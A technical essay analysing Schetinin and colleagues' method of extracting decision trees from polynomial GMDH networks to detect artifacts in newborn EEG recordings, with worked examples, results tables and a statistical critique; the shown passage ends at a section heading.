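Schetinin and colleagues first use a trained network to simplify the data, then choose tests one at a time, without looking ahead as some programs do. They published two versions of this method, the first in Schetinin and Schult's *The Combined Technique for Detection of Artifacts in Clinical Electroencephalograms* (2004) and the second in the 2005 chapter where they warn about trapped trees.

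Schetinin and colleagues developed the method for electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's weak electrical signals, taken from sleeping newborns. Muscle activity, eye movements, the heartbeat and electrode noise spoil parts of these recordings, which experts label as artifacts. Each example is a ten-second segment, and the task is to classify it as an artifact or as normal. In the 2005 version, each segment has 72 features, such as the power of the signal in a frequency band.

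### Growing a polynomial network

The network belongs to the Group Method of Data Handling (GMDH) family, which dates from the late 1960s. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, compares the method to plant breeding. The program fits many small formulas, each with two inputs, keeps the best ones, combines those in pairs, and repeats. It uses roughly half the data to set each formula's coefficients and the other half to choose which formulas to keep. This is meant to prevent overfitting and to filter out inputs that Ivakhnenko calls "harmful" because accuracy rises without them.

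This works only if the second half is large enough. In Ivakhnenko's main example, a model of the British economy, 14 variables give 91 pairs. The program keeps the best 14 formulas in each of six layers, which produces a polynomial of degree 64. There were only 13 data points, ten for fitting and three for checking. The model forecast a value of 0.698 for one economic index in 1969, and the true value was 0.691. The simple trend curve it was meant to improve on gives 0.686, which is slightly closer. Three points are too few to choose reliably among hundreds of formulas. Schetinin and Schult had about 670 checking examples even in their smaller experiment.

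Ivakhnenko's formulas have six coefficients. Schetinin and colleagues use four:

$$y = a + b\,u + c\,v + d\,uv$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are either original inputs or the outputs of earlier neurons, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the neuron's weights. (The 2004 article also prints a fifth term, which must be a misprint because its neurons have only four weights.) The last term lets the effect of one input depend on the other. For instance, $u + v - 2uv$ is the XOR of two yes-no inputs, which a weighted sum of the two cannot represent.

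An earlier paper, Schetinin's *Polynomial Neural Networks Learnt to Classify EEG Signals*, prints a complete network for the newborn data. With its weights rounded, one of the neurons is

$$y = 0.905 - 0.171\,u - 0.162\,v + 0.034\,uv$$

where $u$ is the power of the slowest waves, called subdelta, at one electrode, and $v$ is the variance of subdelta. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network treats an output of 0.5 or more as "normal". By that standard, this neuron classifies a segment with average values as normal, since $y$ is 0.905. If both features are three standard deviations above average, $y$ is about 0.21, which means an artifact. The whole network has 11 such neurons in four layers and uses seven of the 72 features, four of which describe subdelta.

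Standard GMDH tries every pair. With 72 features, that means 2,556 candidates in the first layer. If the program keeps the best 40 percent, a common recommendation, it has more than half a million pairs to try in the second. Schetinin and colleagues therefore draw pairs at random:

1. Train a neuron with one input for each feature, and measure its accuracy.
2. Draw two members of this pool at random, giving the more accurate ones a higher chance.
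3. Fit a new neuron that takes the two as its inputs.
4. Add the new neuron to the pool only if it is more accurate than both of its parents.
5. After a set number of attempts, take the most accurate neuron as the output of the network.

The second step picks neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to their accuracy. On the newborn data, these probabilities are nearly equal, because only 88 of the 1,347 training segments are artifacts and even a neuron that labels every segment "normal" is right 93.5 percent of the time. Most of the selection happens in the fourth step.

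The program fits the four weights of a neuron on one half of the data, A, and checks them on the other half, B. It starts with random weights and repeats the update

$$\mathbf{w}^{k} = \mathbf{w}^{k-1} - \chi\,\frac{U_A\,\boldsymbol{\eta}_A^{k-1}}{\lVert U_A \rVert^{2}}$$

where $\mathbf{w}^{k}$ contains the four weights after $k$ updates, $U_A$ contains the neuron's input values for all examples in A, $\boldsymbol{\eta}_A$ contains its current errors on them, and $\chi$ sets the size of the step. It stops when an update lowers the mean squared error on B by less than a small amount $\delta$. In Schetinin and Schult's *Learning Polynomial Networks for Classification of Clinical Electroencephalograms*, a companion paper about the network alone, $\chi$ is 1.9, $\delta$ is 0.015, and fitting takes no more than 25 steps.

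Standard GMDH calculates the weights directly by least squares. Schetinin and Schult avoid this because least squares suits noise with a bell-shaped distribution, an unrealistic assumption for EEG features. However, their update moves the weights to reduce the squared error on A, so with enough steps it would reach the least-squares weights too, and it differs in practice because it stops early.

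The 2005 chapter also allows a different network in this role, one that starts from the most accurate single input. Each new neuron takes that input, one more input and the outputs of the earlier neurons, and it stays only if it lowers the error on the checking data. On newborn EEGs, the network selected four of the 72 features.

### Keeping the network's inputs and removing its errors

Once the network is complete, the program deletes from the training data every feature that the network does not use. It then cleans the data by deleting every example that the network misclassifies. In the 2005 experiment, these steps reduced 72 features to seven and 1,347 examples to 1,317.

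Schetinin and Schult expect this cleaning to smooth the boundary between the classes, which should make it easier to find a tree that classifies new cases well. Experts sometimes mislabel segments, and a tree needs extra tests to fit those errors. But a network can also misclassify a correctly labelled example because it is unusual. The 30 deleted segments are only 2 percent of the training data, but if most of them were artifacts that the network missed, cleaning removed up to a third of all the artifacts.

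Brodley and Friedl are more cautious about which examples they remove. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, they train a set of classifiers on one part of the data and use them to look for wrong labels in the rest. In their earlier experiments, removing mislabelled examples raised accuracy as long as fewer than 40 percent of the labels were wrong. Schetinin and colleagues judge each example with a network that the same example helped to create, because half A determined the weights and half B determined when fitting stopped and which neurons were kept. The network may therefore have adapted to some wrong labels, which cleaning would leave in place.

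Re-RX, a later algorithm by Setiono and colleagues, cleans the data in the same way. In *Use of an artificial intelligence-based rule extraction approach*, Nagayasu, Fujita and colleagues (2021) list its steps and use a variant of it to predict emergency caesarean sections. Re-RX trains and prunes a network, then keeps only the inputs that survive pruning and the examples the pruned network classifies correctly. It grows a tree from the inputs with discrete values. If one of the resulting rules covers many examples and makes too many errors, Re-RX trains a new network on the examples that rule covers and repeats the process. By contrast, Schetinin and colleagues use their network only once, before the first split.

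### The find-node procedure

A procedure called find-node then grows the tree. It receives the remaining examples of class 0, the remaining examples of class 1, and the set $V$ of inputs that it may test. The 2005 version works as follows:

1. For each input in $V$, find the threshold that puts the fewest examples on the wrong side. Either side may stand for class 1.
2. Choose the input with the fewest errors, and add its test to the tree.
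3. Remove that input from $V$. If $V$ is now empty, stop.
4. If the class-0 side contains any examples of class 1, call find-node on the examples on that side.
5. If the class-1 side contains any examples of class 0, call find-node on the examples on that side.

A side without errors becomes a leaf. Each call passes on its own copy of $V$, so an input that one branch has used is still available in the other.

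Before the tree was developed, Schetinin and Brazhnikov (2000) used the same threshold search in *Diagnostic Rule Extraction Using Neural Networks* to turn laboratory values into yes-no inputs for a network of logical units. For example, to distinguish an infection of the heart from lupus, they split the white blood cell count at 6.2 billion per litre. Their program also compared each unit with its inputs and deleted it if it made more errors than either of them. A unit that only equalled its inputs could stay, whereas in the later networks a unit must improve on its inputs.

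Schetinin and Schult describe their procedure as similar to C4.5, but C4.5 ranks tests by information gain and find-node ranks them by number of errors, so the rankings can differ. Suppose a node has four examples of each class. One test splits them into two groups of four, each with three examples of one class and one of the other. A second test puts two examples of class 0 in one group and the other six examples in the other group. Both tests make two errors, so find-node ranks them equally. Their information gains are 0.189 and 0.311 bits, so C4.5 would rank the second test higher, and that test completes one branch immediately.

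### A worked example

Ten made-up examples illustrate the whole method. Suppose the data have three inputs and the finished network is a single neuron, $y = 0.05\,x_1x_2$, which assigns class 1 when $y$ is at least 0.5. The table omits $x_3$ because the network does not use it.

| Example | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | Network output | Network's class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | keep |
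| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | keep |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | keep |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | keep |
| E | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | keep |
| F | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 | keep |
| G | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | keep |
| H | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 | keep |
| I | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2.70 | 1 | remove |
| J | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | remove |

The neuron deserves its place in the network. The best threshold on $x_1$ alone classifies seven of the ten examples correctly, and the best threshold on $x_2$ alone classifies six. The neuron classifies eight correctly, so it beats both parents. (For simplicity, this count ignores the division into halves.)

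After cleaning, find-node has four examples of each class and two inputs. The best test on $x_1$ is $x_1 > 5$, which puts only E on the wrong side. No test on $x_2$ makes fewer than two errors, so the root is $x_1 > 5$. Examples F, G and H satisfy it and are all of class 1, so that side becomes a leaf.

The other side contains A, B, C, D and E. Since E belongs to class 1, find-node calls itself on these five examples, with only $x_2$ left in $V$. The best test is $x_2 > 6$. It puts E on the correct side but also sends A there, which belongs to class 0. No inputs remain, so the procedure stops with this tree:

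```
x1 > 5: class 1
otherwise:
    x2 > 6: class 1
    otherwise: class 0
```

The tree is right on seven of the eight examples. The second test corrected E at the cost of A.

The 2004 version may test $x_1$ again. If it continues as long as a branch contains any error, it chooses the same first two tests and then separates A from E with $x_1 > 2$:

```
x1 > 5: class 1
otherwise:
    x2 > 6:
        x1 > 2: class 1
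        otherwise: class 0
    otherwise: class 0
```

This tree classifies all eight examples correctly. If the 2004 version allows one error per branch, it stops after the single test $x_1 > 5$ and makes one error.

Without cleaning, I and J would stay in the data, and the 2004 version would need six tests instead of three to fit all ten labels. Two of the extra tests would only separate J from B, C and D, and one would only separate I from F, G and H. The smaller tree is better if the labels of I and J are wrong, but it leaves out two real exceptions if they are right.

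### How the 2004 and 2005 versions differ

| | 2004 article | 2005 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of pairs for new neurons | random | random, weighted by accuracy |
| Data for comparing neurons | both halves | only the half not used to fit the weights |
| End of network growth | after seven failed attempts | after a set number of attempts |
| Thresholds that the tree tries | 150 or 300 random values per input | not specified |
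| Input already tested on the path | available again | no longer available |
| End of a branch | $p$ or fewer errors | no errors, or no inputs left |

Comparing neurons on both halves, as in 2004, is less strict, because a neuron can improve its score by fitting half A very closely. The differences in the tree procedure matter more.

Removing each input after one test limits the depth of the tree, so with seven inputs, no path can have more than seven tests. Such a tree also can't check whether a value lies between two limits, because that takes two tests on the same input. The 2005 procedure therefore could not have produced the best tree from the first experiment of 2004, which tests the power of subdelta at 0.7027 and again at 1.2813, and tests a second feature only for segments between these values.

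The 2004 version needs another way to keep trees small, and uses the number $p$ for this. A higher $p$ ends branches earlier and leaves more errors in them. Schetinin and Schult set $p$ by hand, so the size of their trees depends on this choice as well as on the cleaning.

Random thresholds save time on large datasets but can miss a good split. If the thresholds that best separate the classes cover 1 percent of an input's range, the chance that 300 random values all miss them is about 5 percent, and with 150 values it is about 22 percent. EEG features make a miss more likely. Schetinin shows that the distribution of one of them has a long right tail, so a few extreme segments stretch the range and many of the random values fall where there are hardly any examples.

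### What "projection" means here

Schetinin and colleagues propose to "project an original classification problem into an input space" where most training examples become separable. They don't say what kind of boundary should separate the examples. Projection often means calculating new coordinates. For example, principal component analysis, which they describe earlier in the chapter, replaces the inputs with weighted sums of those inputs.

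In their tree method, projection only means selecting some of the original inputs. A segment with 72 values is reduced to seven of those values, unchanged. The tree does not use the outputs of the hidden neurons, which the network needed to reach its accuracy.

In the worked example, the network separates the eight remaining examples with the curve $x_1x_2 = 10$. A single test on the product $x_1x_2$ would classify all eight correctly, but find-node can only test $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, so it has to approximate the curve with a staircase. The restriction helps the experts, because every test refers to something they already know, such as the power of subdelta, and they don't have to interpret a product or a polynomial.

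The companion paper uses "projection" in yet another sense. Its "projection method" fits a neuron's weights rather than selecting inputs. The name comes from the update step, which projects the current weights onto a plane closer to the region where the error is acceptable.

### Both searches proceed step by step

The network grows one neuron at a time, and the program does not adjust the weights of earlier neurons when it adds a new one. Each neuron must also be an improvement by itself, which can stop growth too early. If the answer is the XOR of three inputs and all combinations are equally common, no formula with only two of the inputs does better than guessing. A neuron that computes the XOR of the first two inputs would be useful to a second neuron that adds the third, but the program rejects the first neuron unless a chance pattern in the data makes it do better than its parents.

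Random pairing gives some protection, because a new run may combine different inputs and so pass a different selection to find-node. Schetinin and Schult ran their method 30 times in each experiment. Within a run, however, find-node is ordinary greedy induction with a different measure. Elsewhere in the 2005 chapter, when discussing trees whose tests are weighted sums, Schetinin and colleagues report that adding features greedily often led to a local minimum of the error when the data were noisy.

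Even the eight cleaned examples contain a trap of this kind. This tree classifies all of them correctly with two tests:

```
x1 > 2.5:
    x2 > 2.5: class 1
    otherwise: class 0
otherwise: class 0
```

It uses each input only once, so the 2005 rules allow it. But $x_1 > 2.5$ makes two errors at the root, C and D, while $x_1 > 5$ makes one. Both versions of find-node therefore start with $x_1 > 5$. C4.5 would too, because that test also has the higher information gain. The 2005 version then ends with two tests and one error, and the 2004 version needs a third test to remove that error.

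## How the method performed on newborn EEG recordings

Schetinin and colleagues tested their extracted trees on only one task, which was detecting artifacts in the EEGs of sleeping newborns. The trees were very small and about as accurate as the networks they were extracted from. The accuracy of both depended heavily on which babies the test data came from.

### The recordings and the labels

Two scalp electrodes, C3 and C4, measured each newborn's brain activity 100 times per second. For each ten-second segment, Schetinin and Schult calculated the signal's absolute and relative power in six frequency bands, from subdelta (below 1.5 cycles per second) to beta 2 (19.5 to 25). They did this for each electrode and for the sum of the two, which gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 features. The 2005 chapter adds variances, which doubles this to 72.

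Experts labelled the segments by eye. They could also look at other signals recorded during the same sleep, such as heart and muscle activity, but the classifiers received only the EEG features. The review *Neonatal Epilepsy* describes such signals as crucial for telling epileptic activity from artifacts, which are particularly frequent in newborns. Some artifacts may therefore be impossible to recognise from the EEG features alone.

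The experiments with extracted trees used two sets of recordings:

| | Two newborns | 40 newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Training segments | 1,347 from one newborn | 17,094 from 20 newborns |
| Test segments | 808 from the other newborn | 21,250 from the other 20 |
| Artifacts in training data (%) | 6.5 | 20.7 |
| Artifacts in test data (%) | 8.8 | 35.6 |
| Accuracy of always answering "normal" (%) | 91.2 | 64.4 |

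The last row is the baseline for every accuracy below. In the two-newborn test, a program that never finds an artifact classifies 91.2 percent of the segments correctly.

Even a useful detector can score below such a baseline. *Customizable automated cleaning of multichannel sleep EEG in SleepTrip* compares a cleaning program with an expert who had marked 4.6 percent of one recording as artifacts. The program found 90 percent of these artifacts, and its accuracy was 95.0 percent. Always answering "clean" would have scored 95.4 percent. Evaluating a classifier therefore also requires its sensitivity, the share of artifacts it finds, and its specificity, the share of normal segments it does not flag.

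### A tree with one test

The 2005 experiment used the two newborns. From the seven selected features and the cleaned data, find-node produced a tree with a single test, on the subdelta power of both electrodes together:

```
subdelta power > 1.081: artifact
otherwise: normal
```

The threshold is in standard deviations above the mean, so anyone who applies the rule to a new recording also needs a mean and a standard deviation.

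This tree misclassified 24 of the 808 test segments, and the polynomial network misclassified 28. Schetinin and colleagues call the result surprising. Always answering "normal" would misclassify 71 segments, about three times as many as the tree does with one readable threshold. The four-segment difference between the tree and the network is too small to show that the tree is more accurate.

Since both classified the same segments, the right comparison is a paired test. It ignores the segments that both got right or both got wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the network got wrong and $c$ the number that only the tree got wrong. The totals give

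$$b - c = 28 - 24 = 4$$

If the two were equally accurate, each of these $b + c$ segments would be like a coin toss. The most favourable case for the tree is $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, where all four tosses land the same way. The two-sided probability of that is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

Any other split gives a larger $p$. With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, $p$ is 0.22, and if the tree and the network shared no errors ($b = 28$, $c = 24$), it is 0.68. So $p$ cannot fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, whichever segments were misclassified. The test also overstates the evidence, because it treats the segments as independent when neighbouring segments of one baby's sleep resemble each other.

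Results for other networks on the same recordings vary by similar amounts. Schetinin trained 100 ordinary feed-forward networks, and the one with the fewest training errors made 31 test errors. A standard GMDH network made 33, and another ordinary network made 24, the same number as the tree.

### Thirty runs on the same two newborns

The 2004 article also compares extracted trees with trees grown directly from the data. Schetinin and Schult repeated each method 30 times and averaged the results. For the two newborns, these were:

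| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Tests in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy trees | 68.9 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary networks | 57.5 | 99.3 | 95.7 | – |
| Standard GMDH networks | 63.1 | 99.9 | 96.6 | – |
| Polynomial networks | 63.1 | 99.5 | 96.3 | – |
| Extracted trees | 65.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 2.4 |

On this newborn, the extracted trees were 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary ones, a difference of fewer than two of the 808 segments and well within the variation between runs. They detected about two fewer of the 71 artifacts. But they were clearly smaller, so an expert has to read an average of 2.4 tests instead of 8.4.

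### The same trees on other newborns

Schetinin and Schult then applied the extracted trees to the 21,250 test segments from 20 other newborns. Accuracy fell from 96.0 to 68.6 percent. Compared with always answering "normal", the trees reduced errors by more than half on the original test newborn and by about an eighth on the other 20.

The higher artifact rate cannot fully explain the drop in performance. Sensitivity fell from 65.8 to 42.5 percent and specificity from 98.9 to 83.0 percent, and neither measure depends directly on how common artifacts are. Differences between babies are one likely cause. Another is the way the recordings were labelled. One expert labelled both original recordings, but two experts with different strategies labelled the larger set, and Schetinin and Schult did not track who labelled which recording.

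They also don't report how often the experts agreed, so it is hard to say what accuracy would count as good. More recent work has used human agreement as a benchmark. *A machine learning artefact detection method for single-channel infant event-related potential studies* describes a detector that was as accurate as individual human raters.

The networks generalised just as badly. In their companion paper, Schetinin and Schult trained polynomial networks on the same first newborn and got 96.3 percent accuracy on the second. On ten further newborns, the networks scored 68.3 percent, below the 69.5 percent for always answering "normal". So the conversion to a tree probably did not cause the drop. Histograms in that paper show that subdelta and theta power was distributed differently even in the two original newborns.

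Training and testing on segments from the same babies hides this problem. Schetinin's *A Learning Algorithm for Evolving Cascade Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which the program merged segments from two newborns and divided them at random into 2,244 for training and 1,210 for testing. The selected cascade network misclassified 3.3 percent of the test segments, compared with 5.5 percent for an ordinary network. Because the training data contained other segments from the same babies, this result is weak evidence of how the network would perform on new patients.

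Current tools address the problem more directly. NeoNaid, a program that estimates brain age and sleep stages from newborn EEGs, checks each recording for artifacts and for inputs unlike its training data. Hermans, Dereymaeker and colleagues (2026), in *Toward automated neonatal EEG analysis*, validated it on data from two independent hospital settings.

### Training on 20 newborns

The 40-newborn experiment trained each method on recordings from 20 babies and tested it on recordings from the other 20. The table also includes balanced accuracy, which *Robin's Viewer*, an article about software for marking EEG artifacts, defines as the average of sensitivity and specificity. A classifier that always answers "normal" has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, however rare artifacts are.

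| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Tests in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy trees | 61.4 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 48.5 |
| Ordinary networks | 57.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 67.7 | – |
| Standard GMDH networks | 52.1 | 84.9 | 73.2 | 68.5 | – |
| Polynomial networks | 53.4 | 84.1 | 73.2 | 68.8 | – |
| Extracted trees | 51.4 | 85.5 | 73.5 | 68.5 | 5.0 |

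These are the method's best results. The extracted trees had about a tenth as many tests as the ordinary ones and were 3.7 percentage points more accurate. They also did better than the extracted trees from the two-newborn experiment, which scored 68.6 percent on the same test segments after learning from one baby.

However, nearly all of the advantage over ordinary trees comes from labeling segments normal more often. Per 1,000 test segments, the extracted trees wrongly discard about 71 fewer normal segments but miss about 36 more artifacts. This raises accuracy because most segments are normal, but balanced accuracy hardly changes. The ordinary trees are preferable if missing an artifact does more than about twice as much harm as losing a normal segment.

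The best of the five accuracies in this experiment is only 9.1 points above the baseline of 64.4 percent, and the extracted trees miss almost half of the artifacts. Later readers can easily overlook this. *The Past, Current, and Future of Neonatal Intensive Care Units* (2023) lists the five accuracies in a table and credits the method with keeping the error down.

The difference in size also calls for caution, because it depends partly on when each program stops. In this experiment, the ordinary trees could split any group of at least 100 segments, about 0.6 percent of the training data. Schetinin, in *An Evolving Cascade Neural Network Technique for Cleaning Sleep Electroencephalograms*, set the minimum at 6 percent for ordinary trees on a different selection of newborns, 20 for training and ten for testing. These trees had only four tests and were 78.8 percent accurate, compared with 79.4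 to 79.8 percent for three kinds of network and 69.5 percent for always answering "normal".

That study did not include extracted trees, and Schetinin chose the stopping limit based on results on the test data, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they show that greedy induction can produce a short tree for this task without a network to select features or remove examples. A fair test of the 2004 method would compare its trees with ordinary trees of the same size.

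### What the 30 runs measure

Schetinin and Schult report that their trees beat the ordinary ones by 2.9 to 4.3 points with 95 percent confidence, and give a significance level below $10^{-14}$. The interval can be reconstructed from the variation between runs. The standard deviation was about 1.3 points for the ordinary trees and 1.4 for the extracted ones, so the difference between two averages of 30 runs has a standard error of

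$$\sqrt{\frac{1.3^2 + 1.4^2}{30}} \approx 0.35 \text{ points.}$$

Two standard errors on either side of the middle of the interval, 3.6 points, give the published limits.

All the runs use the same training and test babies. They differ only in the algorithms' random choices, such as the starting weights, the pairs of neurons and the thresholds that the tree tries. The calculation therefore shows that 30 more runs on these recordings would very probably favour the extracted trees again, but not what would happen with other newborns. With 3,000 runs, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but the data would still come from the same 40 babies.

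Any conclusion about newborns in general rests on a sample of 20 test babies. A simple sign test comparing the two accuracies for each baby would be significant at the 5 percent level only if the extracted trees were more accurate for at least 15 of the 20. The article gives only totals over all 20, so readers cannot run this test.

The article also prints the "best" trees, which Schetinin and Schult chose by their accuracy on the test segments. In the 40-newborn experiment, two trees reached 76.5 percent. If accuracies vary around 73.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest of 30 accuracies will average about 76.4 percent by chance. The average accuracy of the trees is therefore a better estimate of what a user can expect.

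### Slow waves or fast waves

One of these two trees compares beta 2 power with a threshold of 0.1599. The other tests beta 2 power twice, but the lower threshold never changes the class, so the tree is equivalent to a single test at 0.1765.

Beta 2 is the fastest of the six bands, while the 2005 tree tests subdelta, the slowest. The best tree from the 2004 two-newborn experiment also relies mainly on subdelta. A doctor would therefore learn from one set of recordings to look for strong slow waves, and from the other to look for strong fast waves.

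Schetinin and Schult point out that the beta 2 rule resembles a method for detecting muscle artifacts that Brunner and colleagues published in 1996. That method compares the high-frequency power of a four-second segment with the average over a three-minute window. The resemblance gives some support to the beta 2 rule, but not to the subdelta rule. However, the tree does not make this comparison with background activity, and Schetinin and Schult acknowledge that a single feature cannot perform well enough without it.

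The change of band may have a physical cause. Muscle activity adds mostly fast signals and movement adds mostly slow ones, so the first two newborns may have produced different artifacts from the others. The change could also come from redundant features. Schetinin found that each of four features in a cascade network had correlations close to 1 with some of the remaining features, and gives this as the reason networks with different structures did equally well. That network learned from EEG segments from two newborns, and its most important feature was beta 2. The features a network selects are therefore weak evidence about what causes or identifies artifacts in general.

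### The probabilities in the leaves

The 2004 trees give a number for each leaf, the share of training segments there that are artifacts. The best one-test tree looks like this:

```
beta 2 power ≥ 0.1599: artifact (0.9965)
otherwise: normal (0.0045)
```

An expert would naturally conclude that a segment above the threshold has a 99.65 percent chance of being an artifact, and one below it a chance of 0.45 percent. The tree's results on the test data contradict this. Its sensitivity was 50.9 percent and its specificity 90.6 percent, and 35.6 percent of the segments were artifacts. Among segments above the threshold, the share of artifacts was therefore

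$$\frac{0.356 \times 0.509}{0.356 \times 0.509 + 0.644 \times 0.094} \approx 0.75$$

and among those below it,

$$\frac{0.356 \times 0.491}{0.356 \times 0.491 + 0.644 \times 0.906} \approx 0.23$$

About a quarter of the segments the tree rejects are normal. Almost a quarter of the segments it accepts are artifacts, which is about 50 times the stated probability.

Cleaning makes the probabilities at the leaves too extreme. Suppose 100 training segments reach a leaf, the network classifies all of them as artifacts, and 75 actually are. Cleaning removes the other 25, leaving only artifacts, so the leaf's artifact probability becomes 100 percent instead of 75.

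The best tree from the two-newborn experiment confirms that the counts come from the cleaned data. Two of its four leaves contain no artifacts, and the other two have artifact shares of 0.9726 and 0.8571. Because the training data had only 88 artifacts, these shares can only be 71 out of 73 for the first leaf and either 6 out of 7 or 12 out of 14 for the second. The tree therefore contains 77 or 83 artifacts, so cleaning must have removed 11 or 5.

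The artifact rate was also higher in the test data, but this cannot explain the gap. At the training rate of 20.7 percent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 59 and 12 percent, still far from the stated values. The test recordings came from different babies, which may account for part of the gap, but the published numbers are not enough to separate this effect from that of cleaning.

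A simple partial remedy is to grow the tree on cleaned data, then run all the original training segments through it and recalculate the share of artifacts in each leaf. Recordings from babies not used in training would give a better estimate. *A Bayesian model averaging methodology for detecting EEG artifacts* instead averages over many models to give experts a more accurate level of confidence in each decision.

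### Agreement with the network

None of these experiments measured the trees' fidelity to the network, but the error counts for the 2005 tree limit what its fidelity could have been. With two classes, the tree and the network disagree on a segment exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so they disagree on $b + c$ segments. This number is between 4 (if the network made every error the tree made) and 52 (if they had no errors in common), so the tree's fidelity on the 808 test segments was between 93.6 and 99.5 percent.

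For the 40-newborn experiment, the published averages put much wider limits on fidelity, from about 47 to 98 percent. The polynomial networks and extracted trees had almost the same average accuracy, 73.2 and 73.5 percent, but they could have made their errors on largely different segments.

The labels in the cleaned data match the network's answers, so the numbers in the leaves indirectly show that the one-test tree agreed with its network on more than 99.5 percent of those segments. The cleaned data contains only training segments that the network classified correctly, so this agreement doesn't show whether the tree reproduces the network's mistakes.

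The missing count of disagreements between the tree and the network matters most to a clinician who reads the 2005 tree as an account of how the seven-input network classifies segments. The tree disagrees with the network on at least 52 segments, nearly twice as many as the network got wrong. Comparing the two sets of outputs on the test segments would have been enough to get the exact number.

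## Does the projection make the classes separable and free the tree?

Schetinin and colleagues need only a few sentences to explain why their method should produce good trees. Their reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. The trained network uses the relevant inputs and leaves out the rest.
2. The training examples that it misclassifies are mostly noise.
3. Without those inputs and examples, the boundary between the classes is much simpler, and most of the examples become separable.
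4. A greedy tree grown from the simplified data classifies new cases well.

They do not prove these claims. Their experiments cannot test each claim separately, because the method always removes inputs and examples together.

### Inputs that matter to the network and inputs that matter to the tree

If a network classifies well, the features it kept must carry enough information for the task, but the features it dropped may be useful too. Both papers describe polynomial networks trained on the same newborn's EEG. The network in the 2005 chapter kept seven features and the best network that Schetinin and Schult published in 2004 kept eight, but they share only one, subdelta power at electrode C4. This is partly because three of the seven are variances, which the 2004 data did not include. Redundancy among the EEG features may explain much of the remaining difference.

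Input selections that work equally well for a network may differ in how well they work for a tree. The 2004 network kept the subdelta power at C3 and at C4 and dropped their sum, which a neuron can compute from the two. A tree of axis-parallel splits on the two powers can only approximate a threshold on their sum. The one-test tree of 2005 tests this sum, so find-node could not have produced that tree if its network had also dropped the sum.

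### Three meanings of "separable"

The third claim depends on the kind of boundary. The network's own decision surface may separate the classes, or a single hyperplane (a flat boundary), or a few axis-parallel splits. Data can be separable in one of these ways and not in another:

| Data | By a polynomial network | By one hyperplane | Axis-parallel tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two yes-no inputs | yes | no | 3 |
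| Class 1 whenever $x_1 > x_2$ | yes | yes | more, the closer the examples lie to the line |
| The eight cleaned examples from the worked example | yes | yes, $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 = 6.5$ | 2 |

Cleaning guarantees only that the network's surface separates the remaining examples, which is true by definition, however bad the network is. Suppose a network labelled all 1,347 training segments of the first newborn "normal". Cleaning would delete all 88 artifacts, and the network would classify all 1,259 remaining segments correctly.

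The guarantee does ensure that two remaining examples with identical values on the kept inputs have the same label, because the network's output is the same for both. An axis-parallel tree can therefore classify all the remaining examples correctly, but it may have to be very large.

Removing examples can also make the classes separable by a hyperplane. In the worked example, no straight line separates the classes in the original ten examples, but one does after examples I and J are removed. Whether this happens depends on which examples the network gets wrong.

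In the 2005 experiment, Find-node stopped after one test with six inputs left. The printed procedure allows this only if that test separated all 1,317 cleaned segments perfectly, so if the program followed it, the classes were separable in all three senses.

However, this simple boundary existed before cleaning. A tree that makes no errors on the cleaned data can misclassify only those original examples that cleaning removed. Cleaning removed at most 30 of the 1,347 original training segments, so the same one-test tree was already right on at least 97.8 percent of them. The removed exceptions would have made the greedy program keep adding tests, which a pruning rule is also meant to prevent.

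### What dropping inputs can do

Dropping inputs, unlike dropping examples, can never make classes separable by a hyperplane. Let $z$ be the inputs that the network keeps and $u$ the ones it drops. If $w \cdot z > t$ separates the classes, then so does

$$w \cdot z + 0 \cdot u > t$$

in the original space. Classes that no hyperplane separates with all 72 features therefore cannot become separable by one with seven of them. The same argument applies to trees, because a tree that tests only the kept inputs is also a tree on the full set. The best tree of a given size can only stay as accurate on the training examples or become less accurate.

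In fact, having fewer dimensions makes separation harder. Cover showed in 1965 how many ways of dividing $N$ points into two classes a hyperplane in $d$ dimensions can achieve, provided that no $d+1$ of the points lie on one hyperplane:

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For the four corners of a square, $N$ is 4 and $d$ is 2, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A line can therefore separate the classes in 14 of the 16 possible labelings, all except XOR and its reverse. If the four points are collinear, it can separate them in only 8.

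Suppose someone labels 100 examples by tossing a coin. With 72 inputs, a hyperplane separates the two classes more than 99.999 percent of the time. With seven inputs, the probability is about $2.5 \times 10^{-20}$. The program can choose its seven inputs from the 72 in about 1.5 billion ways, but the probability that any of these sets makes the classes separable is still below $4 \times 10^{-11}$. Perfect separation by a hyperplane is therefore good evidence of a real pattern in seven dimensions but no evidence of one in 72.

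A greedy tree benefits in the same way. Suppose four examples of each class reach a node. An irrelevant numerical input can put them in any of 70 equally likely class orders, and in two of these a single threshold separates the classes perfectly. The chance that at least one irrelevant input does this is 18 percent with seven independent inputs and 88 percent with 72, so a program that considers all the features will often choose a meaningless test near the bottom of the tree. EEG features are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but using fewer features still lowers the chance of a meaningless test.

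Dropping inputs can therefore help only by shrinking the search, so that fewer useless tests can look good by chance or be chosen over a useful one.

### A case where the projection frees the tree

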